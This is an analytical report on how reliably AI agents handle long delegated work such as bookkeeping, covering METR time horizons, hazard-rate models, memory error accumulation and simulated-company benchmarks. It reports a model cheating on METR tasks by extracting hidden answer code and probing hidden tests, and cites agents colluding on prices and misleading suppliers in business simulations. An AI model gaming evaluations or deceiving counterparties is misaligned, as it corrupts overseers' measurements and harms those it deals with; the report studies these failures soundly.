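Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The firm would want its bookkeepers to be at least 95% reliable, but the study had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

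Agents soon began to exceed what the test could measure, so METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

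| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR detected and on how it worded the instructions.

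For delegation, cheating should count as failure. A bookkeeper whose ledger is $340 short of the bank balance could post $340 to a miscellaneous account and report that the two agree. A test that compared only the totals would pass this work, even though the books would still be wrong.

A long horizon on METR's suite would also be only indirect evidence about the bookkeepers, because the tasks are mainly software work that a program can score and each agent works alone. The horizon's length also depends on which people METR timed. In a small set of real software fixes, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be seven to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. An accountant who already knows the firm would likewise close the month faster than a newcomer.

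### Does the hazard fall as the work goes on?

If the hazard falls during a job, a team that gets through the first week without trouble deserves more trust in the second. If it rises, the firm should split long jobs and check the work after each part.

Ord (2025) began the debate with *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which showed that a constant hazard rate fits the results of Kwa and colleagues about as well as their own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the increase in task length that halves its chance of success. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was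 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which is close given the noise.

People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but that is the prediction for six hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours each, so the correct prediction is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, and people exceeded it by more than Ord's figure implies.

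Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape κ is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

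The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a very large one at the success rates a firm needs. The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 6% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 6 minutes | 2.5 hours | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 20% |

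The last two give similar estimates for 40-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ twelvefold. In the fits Ord compared, the difference was twentyfold. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the 14 language models Hamilton compared, and METR's curve fitted better for the other seven, so the data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", so a firm shouldn't infer one from a published 50% horizon.

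### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A fitted curve can have a falling hazard even if no single task does. Suppose an agent starts 100 easy jobs and 100 hard ones. In every hour, 5% of the easy jobs still running fail, and 50% of the hard ones. Both hazards are constant:

| Hour | Easy jobs still running | Hard jobs still running | Failures in the hour | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
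| 1 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 95 | 50 | 30 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 90 | 25 | 17 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 86 | 12 | 11 | 10.7% |

The overall hazard falls because the hard jobs fail early and leave mostly easy ones, not because the agent becomes safer. METR compares separate tasks of different lengths instead of following the same jobs hour by hour, but the result is the same if every length has the same mix of easy and hard tasks. In this example, success would be 72.5% on one-hour tasks, 57.6% on two-hour tasks and 49.1% on three-hour tasks.

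Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper, and in November Zhao (2026) proved its extent in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In Zhao's model, the hazard changes over time in the same way for every task, with shape a, but some tasks are harder than others by a constant factor. A curve of METR's form with steepness β can then come from any shape a that is at least as large as β. For example, a curve with a β of 0.8 could come from tasks whose hazard falls (a = 0.8), stays constant (a = 1) or rises (a = 2). All three produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not show which is correct. The curve reveals something about the direction of the hazard within tasks only if β is above 1, in which case the hazard must rise somewhere.

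When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and a wide spread of difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's values below 1 are therefore not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work. The same is true of the low value for people, who also faced both easy and hard tasks.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives the missing information. Under a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. This holds for every task, easy or hard, so it also holds for the average. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability (0.95² + 0.5²)/2 = 57.6%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks.

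Suppose instead that agents succeeded on only 50% of the two-hour tasks. One long run would then be riskier than two short ones, so the hazard would be rising within tasks. If they succeeded on 65%, it would be falling. In Zhao's model the relation is

pass^2 at length t = pass@1 at length 2^(1/a) × t

With a constant hazard, a is 1 and the factor is 2. If a is 2, the factor is only 1.41.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs, in both the original suite and the enlarged one. In none of the main analyses was the 95% interval for any model entirely on the side of a falling hazard. For the strongest models, meaning those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely on the side of a rising one:

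| Runs used | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches only | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks with measured human times only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against errors caused by outages. If an outage hits a batch of runs that testers launched together, those runs all fail together, and the test would wrongly indicate a rising hazard.

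Merlet Echavarría (2026) also analyzed these data, which allows a rough cross-check. Zhao reports that the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard were constant, it would be four times shorter.

These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Repeated runs of a task are independent, at least when they come from different batches.
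- Long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard ones as short tasks.
- METR's decisions to rerun or exclude a task had nothing to do with how the agents did on it.
- The curve METR fits has the right form.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption is the weakest, because METR never gives agents the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, the results may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The result also disappears in the enlarged suite when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing (bottom row of the table). The proof that a single curve can't show a falling hazard is much stronger than the evidence that the hazard rises.

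A firm can run an experiment that is missing from METR's data. It could take a past month and give the team the first half of the transactions 20 times, then the whole month 20 times, starting fresh each time. If the team gets the half-month right in 16 runs (80%), a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.8² = 64% for the whole month, provided the second half is no harder than the first. A success rate near 40% would suggest that errors build up. With 20 runs, the firm could detect only a large difference like this one, because the 95% interval around 8 successes in 20 runs is about 19% to 64%.

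### Do long tasks fail even faster than the formula predicts?

*Beyond pass@1* claims that reliability falls faster than the formula (1 − ε)^T predicts, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. This is more pessimistic than the claim in Ord's first paper. The study ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, three times each and with two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in total.

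The evidence that models succeed less often on longer tasks than the formula predicts is two chosen examples. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task counts as four short ones, the formula predicts success on 0.758^4 = 33% of long tasks, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, the formula predicts success on 28.6% of medium tasks if each counts as two short ones, but the model succeeded on 12.1%.

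The study's own averages contradict the general claim. Mean success was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, while 0.763^4 is only 34%. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the ten models differ a lot and the power of an average is lower than the average of the powers. The last column below therefore applies the formula to each model separately and then takes the mean. It extends the study's doubling to the longest tasks, counting each as eight short ones:

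| Tasks (human time) | Mean success | Prediction from the mean | Mean of the ten predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 5 minutes) | 76.3% | | |
| Medium (5 to 30 minutes) | 59.8% | 58% | 62% |
| Long (30 to 120 minutes) | 50.5% | 34% | 46% |
| Very long (over 120 minutes) | 52.1% | 11% | 29% |

Success on medium tasks was slightly below the fairer prediction, but success on long and very long tasks was above it. Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, succeeded on long tasks more often than individually predicted. The formula would be even less accurate with realistic task lengths, since an hour-long task is more like 20 short tasks than four.

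This doesn't mean that the agents recovered from their mistakes, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would also slow the decline, as in the example above. The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. With partial credit for unfinished work, the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones, while the score for software fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

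There is also little support for the explanation that mistakes lead to more mistakes. The study cites the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask, which for GLM-4.5 Air rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But an agent that fails that early may have found the task too hard from the start.

Short tests can rank models wrongly for long tasks. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on short tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but scored 34.3% and 54.5% on very long ones. GLM-4.5 Air was the best of the ten models on short tasks but only fourth on very long ones. These are not the strongest models available, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer ones, but a firm still can't assume that newer models will rank the same on long tasks as on short ones.

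The study also gave agents a notepad, which never improved the partial-credit score on long tasks and lowered it for six models. But those agents could still see their whole conversation, while the bookkeepers lose theirs and depend on their notes, so the comparison is of limited use for the bookkeepers.

### A million steps without an error

The formula (1 − ε)^T predicts near-certain failure on very long jobs only if the per-step error rate ε stays the same. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reduced ε by having agents vote on every step.

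Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system works in three steps:

1. It gives each agent a single move to make. The agent sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position.
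2. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, which are signs that the model has become confused.
3. It keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins by a lead of m votes with probability

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

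Meyerson and colleagues report error rates on the order of one in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At that rate, a single agent per step would make about 1,050 errors in the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, a step fails about once in a billion times, so the chance of any error in the million steps is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer job would need few extra votes per step. In the full run, the small model GPT-4.1 mini made every move correctly.

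This is the best reply to the view that long jobs must fail, because it shows that the design of a system can matter more than the error rate of its model. But it was one run of one puzzle, and the puzzle met several conditions that most work does not:

- *The method was known.* The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the agents had only to carry it out.
- *The steps were tiny and defined in advance.* A short description of the disks told each agent everything it needed.
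- *The right answer was the most likely one at every step.* Otherwise, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.
- *Errors were mostly independent.* In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice.
- *The system could compare answers exactly.* Two agents that chose the same move wrote the same thing.

Errors were not fully independent even here. With looser rules for discarding answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. If the model's most likely answer had been wrong on one step in 100,000, about ten steps would have gone wrong however many votes the system collected.

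Some bookkeeping comes close to these conditions. The team posts about 3,600 transactions a year, and agents can vote on the account code for each one. With an error rate of 1%, a single agent would get 36 codes wrong a year. Requiring a lead of three votes to accept a code would reduce this to 0.004 a year if the agents' errors were independent. But if all the agents make the same ten of those 36 errors, voting will not remove those ten.

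Splitting the work so finely also prevents an agent from using information from earlier steps. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same kind of isolation on the Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, points out that an agent that can't see the earlier steps can't be confused by mistakes in them. In the Towers of Hanoi, the agent doesn't need the earlier steps, because the position of the disks contains everything relevant to the next move. In bookkeeping, however, the right treatment of a June invoice may depend on a contract that the team read in January.

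## Errors that persist in continuing operation

When the bookkeepers rely in June on notes they made in January, a mistake in those notes becomes a mistake in June's books. Short tests leave this out, so they may make an organization look more reliable than it will be after months of work. The argument has five premises:

1. Benchmarks reset the environment after each task, so no run starts with the errors of the one before.
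2. A working organization keeps its memory, files and commitments.
3. Its agents therefore use false records that they made earlier.
4. Using false records leads them to write more.
5. Some of the harm appears only after a delay, when a short trial is already over.

Few people would dispute that benchmarks reset and that firms keep files. How much this matters depends on what agents do with the files.

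### What a reset leaves out

Testers reset benchmarks such as τ-bench and APEX-Accounting after every run because otherwise two agents would soon face different tasks, and one bad run could spoil all the later ones. Resetting also loses nothing if each day's work is independent of the day before, as it is for a script that records the rent.

Resets can make an organization look worse than it is, because they delete what it has learned. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had agents practise on 500 tasks in each of three benchmarks (household chores, online shopping and school science) and then tested them on new tasks. Averaged over three models, agents succeeded about 41% of the time without any memory of earlier tasks and 53.5% of the time when they could look up records of their own past runs. Agents that stored only the rules they had inferred from those runs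 succeeded 49.0% of the time, and agents that stored both records and rules did no better. Whether continuing operation helps or hurts therefore depends partly on what the agents store.

### How long a false record lasts

*MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory during a dialogue, and 80% of the distorted records were still there at the end. The distorted records raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of its wrong answers cited them. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence to consult, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. The bookkeepers could check a false note about the bank balance against the bank statement, but they had no such record of what the owner said on the phone.

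*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports an even larger effect from replacing a correct memory with a distorted one, which raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 points. Deleting the memory did at least as much harm on questions that required it. An answer can therefore depend heavily on one record, but these figures do not measure how often ordinary work depends on a false one.

A record can also become false after an agent writes it, for example when a supplier changes banks. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), outdated memories that the agent had failed to drop caused 16 of 25 sampled recommendation errors.

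In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that errors fade. They planted one error at the third turn of a 15-turn conversation and compared the later turns with those of the same conversation without the error. In the next turn, the error appeared in two small models' answers 58 and 64 percentage points more often than in the error-free version. Twelve turns after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

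Some of this fading probably happened only because the subject changed. When the researchers asked about the planted fact directly, the error kept coming back for longer. The error also gradually disappeared from a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, but stayed in one that stored each exchange separately. The bookkeepers' files are closer to the second design, and the bookkeepers have to decide how to book a supplier's repairs each time an invoice arrives.

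Xiao and colleagues also tested repairs. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the error's remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. So errors can be repaired, but the researchers had a clean copy to restore and knew exactly what was wrong. A firm has to notice the error first. It may also have made commitments that editing its files can't undo, such as a promise to pay a supplier $2,340 by the 30th.

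### How one false record becomes several

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes "history error accumulation", in which an agent treats early mistakes as fact and builds later steps on them. If the bookkeepers copy January's false note into six monthly summaries, correcting the note leaves the error in all six summaries, which appear to confirm each other.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested almost exactly this case. For each of 190 questions, they stored an old answer that was wrong for the current question, had the system retrieve it six times, and then added a verified correction. When the system only read the old answer, it answered the question correctly 98% of the time. When it also wrote a reworded copy back to memory after each retrieval, that fell to between 64% and 68%, depending on the memory software. The copies competed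 with the correction for the few places in the list of retrieved records. They were still nearly as prominent after 30 more queries during which the system wrote nothing new.

The test forced the system to write six copies, so it measures the effect of copies but not how often agents make them. Li and colleagues also tried a remedy that counts all copies from one source as one piece of evidence and prioritizes verified corrections. It raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with one model. But when the correction was missing or unreliable, it lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%.

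False records can also multiply without being copied. An agent that follows a bad rule leaves a record of its actions, and may later infer the same rule from that record. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Deleting the original rule doesn't stop it, because the records made under the rule remain. In four comparisons, agents that discarded their inferred rules after each task succeeded 3 to 28 percentage points more often than agents that stored them.

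The study flagged stored rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This pattern supports the advice to keep original documents and work out the rules again when needed. It doesn't prove that bad rules lead to more bad rules, because hard tasks could produce the same pattern by lowering success for both parent and descendant.

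Agents also turn true records into false ones by rewriting them. *Memory Is a Derivation* followed stored memories through repeated rewriting. For Google's Gemma model, one measure of drift rose from 8% to 70% by the fourth round, and the other rose from 16% to 78%. In one example, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. The bookkeepers might similarly turn "this may be deductible" into "this is deductible". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared ways of keeping memory. Accuracy was 43.2% when the agent rewrote its memory in place, 50.0% when it only added to it, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of its runs.

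### When an agent sees its own mistakes

An agent's earlier errors may also make it worse at unrelated steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, became less accurate, though they were almost perfect when the history had no errors. Zhao cites the study as a direct measurement of changes within a task, which time-horizon curves can't show.

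Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. It isn't clear which other models avoid the effect. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in the same study, but it did so in a single turn, with no earlier answers to mislead it. The study also predates the models of 2026, so a firm would have to repeat the test with the model it plans to use.

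A model that escapes the effect may still leave the earlier error uncorrected. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total is wrong. An analyst that correctly adds $500 to a wrong balance would pass this test, but the books would still be wrong.

The task is artificial, so the researchers also read annotated records of failed runs on more realistic benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a household benchmark looked similar, but they caution that these judgments are subjective.

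*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used tasks closer to bookkeeping in 10,664 runs with nine models. In the ledger tasks, an agent made a series of updates to several account balances and then reported one of them. In the reference-chain tasks, it tracked a variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractions. Across the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after their first error. Old errors may explain part of this drop, because a wrong balance stays wrong until someone corrects it.

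Showing the model only the most recent turns made it more reliable in the running-total task, but Mittal found that a shortened history made performance decline faster. One possible reason for the difference is that the last total is all the model needs from the history, whereas an agent tracking several balances can lose information it needs later. The bookkeepers, who see only their latest notes unless they search, may have the same problem.

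Mittal's results are weak evidence about current systems, because the models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Each run also started without anything left over from earlier runs, so errors carried over between steps but not between jobs. The paper's projection of 42% success on eight-step tasks is not usable, because it is supposed to follow from a reliability of 0.61 per step, and 0.61^8 is about 2%.

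### Harm that comes late, and time to repair it

Suppose the analyst books $6,000 of repairs as equipment in January. Reported profit is a little too high, but the ledger still matches the bank and the owner sees nothing wrong. The error does its damage the following year, when the firm files its tax return. In a one-month trial, January would have counted as a success.

None of the experiments above follows an organization for months, so the evidence for delayed harm is indirect. The best of this evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found that an error can disappear from a model's ordinary answers but return in response to certain questions.

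The best objection to this argument is that the delay also gives the firm time to act. The bookkeepers have eleven more month-ends at which to find the mistake. A supplier may complain, or the owner may ask why the firm has so much more equipment. A benchmark that stops after each task does not count corrections made later. Persistent errors therefore accumulate only if the team makes them faster than it removes them.

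### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. An organization adds a = 2 new false records a day and removes a share r = 10% of the existing stock. Each existing false record also leads to b = 0.05 new ones a day. If F is the stock today, tomorrow's stock is

F' = F + a + bF − rF

The stock stops growing when additions equal removals. Setting F' equal to F gives

F = a/(r − b) = 2/(0.10 − 0.05) = 40

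If each false record leads to 0.09 new ones a day instead of 0.05, the stock settles at 2/0.01 = 200. If it leads to 0.11, false records multiply faster than the team removes them, and the stock never settles. Starting from zero, the three cases develop as follows:

| Day | b = 0.05 | b = 0.09 | b = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 31 | 52 | 70 |
| 90 | 40 | 119 | 290 |
| 365 | 40 | 195 | 7,357 |

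After a week, the organizations have almost the same number of false records. If false records appear and disappear at random, chance would typically move each count by about four, which is more than the difference between them. So a one-week trial can hardly distinguish an organization that will settle at 40 false records from one that will settle at 200 or never settle, though the difference is obvious after 90 days.

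The model also shows why the objection about repair matters. If the organization heading for 200 false records removed 15% of them a day instead of 10%, it would settle at 2/0.06, or about 33. Halving new errors from 2 to 1 a day would lower the total only to 100. When false records reproduce almost as fast as the team removes them, a slightly better review process can reduce their number more than a much more accurate analyst can.

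None of the studies above measured how many new false records each existing one produces per day, so real values could be far from 0.05 or 0.09. The rates may also change, because agents might find errors faster once enough have accumulated to cause visible trouble, or more slowly once the easily found ones are gone.

### What a longer trial has to record

The trial should report both the share of the team's records that are false and the estimated number, because the share can fall while the number rises. On fixed dates, an auditor should draw a random sample from everything the team keeps, including notes and old summaries, and check it against ground truth. Suppose the team has 1,000 records on day 30 and 3,000 on day 90, and the auditor checks 400 each time. If 21 are false the first time and 16 the second, the share has fallen from 5.3% to 4%, but the estimated number of false records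 has risen from about 53 to 120.

For each error, someone should note when it entered the records and when the team or the auditor found it, which gives its age when found. If the team finds 10% of its remaining false records each day, whatever their age, the average false record will be about ten days old when found. A rising average suggests that early checks are missing errors.

The ages of the errors that the team itself finds can be misleading, though. Suppose the team makes two errors a day, one that it has a 20% chance of finding each day and one that it never finds. The errors it corrects will be only about five days old on average, which looks excellent. Yet by day 90 it will have about 95 false records, 90 of which its own checks can't find. The ages of the errors in the auditor's sample would reveal this.

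In the model, if b is 0.05, the stock of errors is 31 on day 30 and near its peak, with only about eight more accumulating by day 90. If b is 0.09, the stock is 52 on day 30 and grows by another 67 over the same period. The firm needs at least three audits to see whether growth is slowing, and should also check whether the errors are getting older.

Fault injection can give an earlier estimate of the rates. A tester could plant 100 labelled false records in a copy of the team's files, let the team work for a week, and trace every new false record that depends on a planted one. If 10% were removed each day, about 48 would remain at the end of the week. The planted records would lead directly to about 26 new ones if b is 0.05 and about 47 if b is 0.09, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

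The tester would still have to assume that the team treats planted records like its own. A week is also too short to show whether the team is as likely to find a false record that has gone undetected for three months as one it wrote yesterday.

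## Trials in simulated companies

In a simulated-company trial, agents run an invented business for many simulated days without a reset. Simulated months can pass in a few real hours. This makes the trial more like the work a firm would delegate than a short benchmark is, and a failure costs no real money.

### How a trial is built

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, set a pattern that later trials followed. An agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. The trial has six parts:

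- *Hidden market state:* every product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price. The agent has to work these out from what sells.
- *Tools:* the agent emails suppliers, searches the web and checks its stock. It gives instructions to a second agent, which fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash.
- *Simulated days:* each use of a tool takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. Every morning the agent learns what it sold.
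- *Limited context:* the agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history.
- *Persistent notes:* a notepad and two databases hold anything older that the agent chose to save.
- *Final score:* the agent's net worth is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,218 over five runs. A person with no preparation made $844 in a single run. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged $907, did so in four.

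In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly believed its orders had already arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. After about 18 simulated days it decided to close the business, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such collapses and when the agent's context filled up, so a larger memory alone might not have prevented them.

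A tester who looked only at the final scores could mistake a complete breakdown for a month of slow sales, because a machine that sells nothing loses just $2 a day. Sonnet's lowest net worth was $476, only $24 below the starting balance.

### What the 2026 trials add

Five trials from 2026 make the business harder to run, each in a different way. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a start-up where about a third of the clients are untrustworthy. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extends the trial to 500 days, during which competitors and customers' tastes change. It also replaces most role-playing language models with fixed rules, because a model playing a supplier, as in Vending-Bench, can reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

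*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people running the same online shop. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace with real supplier listings from Alibaba.com and 60 scripted competitors. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which agents run all six firms: two farms, two roasters and two retailers.

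| Trial | Simulated time | Models and runs | Highest score | Spread and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 1 year | 12 models, 3 runs each | Claude Opus 4.6: mean of $1.27 million from $200,000 | 7 of 12 models lost money on average |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | 16 models, 3 runs each | Claude Fable 5: best run of $12.6 million from $1 million | 1 of Fable's 3 runs went bankrupt |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | 8 models in 2 set-ups, 3 runs each | Qwen3.7-Max: mean of RMB 59,460 from RMB 3,000 | Standard deviation 55% of the mean |
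| Business Arena | 30 days | 15 models, 10 runs each | Gemini 3.1 Pro: mean of $188,488 from $80,000 | Standard deviation $66,641; 1 of 10 runs lost money |
| CoffeeBench | 90 days | 8 models, 3 runs each | Claude Sonnet 5.5: mean income of $15,925 | Standard deviation $3,541 |

Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, also has a second version of it and a multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several vending businesses compete for the same customers. Sugiura and colleagues note that all the agents in the Arena run the same kind of business, whereas the firms in CoffeeBench also depend on each other for supplies and sales. They cite reports by Andon Labs and Anthropic of agents that colluded on prices and misled suppliers in business simulations.

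TheAgentCompany is a 2024 benchmark that He and colleagues describe as a simulated software company with agents as digital workers. They report that the best agent completed 30% of the tasks. The tasks are separate, so the score measures how often an agent finishes a piece of office work, but not whether its mistakes ruin its work later in the week.

### Remembering bad clients and following up

In YC-Bench, untrustworthy clients offer attractive rewards and increase the work after the agent accepts the job. The deadline becomes almost impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35% of the advertised reward. These clients are not labeled, so the agent has to notice that their jobs keep failing. It also has to write their names in its notepad, because it sees only its last 20 turns.

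Jobs from bad clients made up 32% of the market, and half of the models accepted them at an even higher rate. Such clients caused 47% of bankruptcies, according to He and colleagues, who also found that notepad use was the strongest predictor of success. The notes may not have caused the success, though, since better models may take more notes.

Agents can also become inactive. Shi and colleagues gave agents a chance to act every 12 simulated hours, or 60 times in 30 days. For every 30-day period, they calculated the share of these chances at which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools, then used the lowest share as its score. An agent that used all 60 chances in most months but only 12 in its least active month would score 20%.

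The people scored 100% and the agents between 10.6% and 99.4%. Inactivity is not always a mistake, because a shop that is doing well may need no changes. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most of any agent with a score of only 22.2%. But the records of individual runs include some clear failures:

- Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 chances to act.
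- Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the trial and stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days to go.
- Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. Its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

These errors arose naturally, but they persisted like the ones other researchers planted in agents' memories, and two of them did damage for months. The bookkeepers could make similar errors. For example, their researcher might decide in April that a supplier never sends receipts and stop asking for them.

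The three people had never run an online shop, yet they finished with RMB 217,610 on average. The best combination of model and software averaged 27% of that. The people sourced more expensive products as their cash grew and changed their range with the seasons. Three people are too few to show how well people do in general, but the gap is large.

Agents can also be usefully compared with a simple script. In CEO-Bench, a script with fixed prices and a few spending rules ended with $15.8 million, more than any model. This comparison favors the script, because Chen and colleagues searched through many versions and reported the best. Still, in MerchantBench, a script that made daily checks and restocked the shop using a market report also beat six of the 16 combinations of model and software. Before delegating routine work to agents, a firm should check whether a script would do it better.

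### Good averages and bad runs

A firm that delegates its books gets one run of the year, so the average over many runs can mislead it. Business Arena shows this best, because it has ten runs per model:

| Model | Mean final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that kept the initial $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 10 of 10 |
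| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 4 of 10 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average result but lost money in one run. Claude Opus 4.8 made a profit on average, even though it lost money in six of its ten runs.

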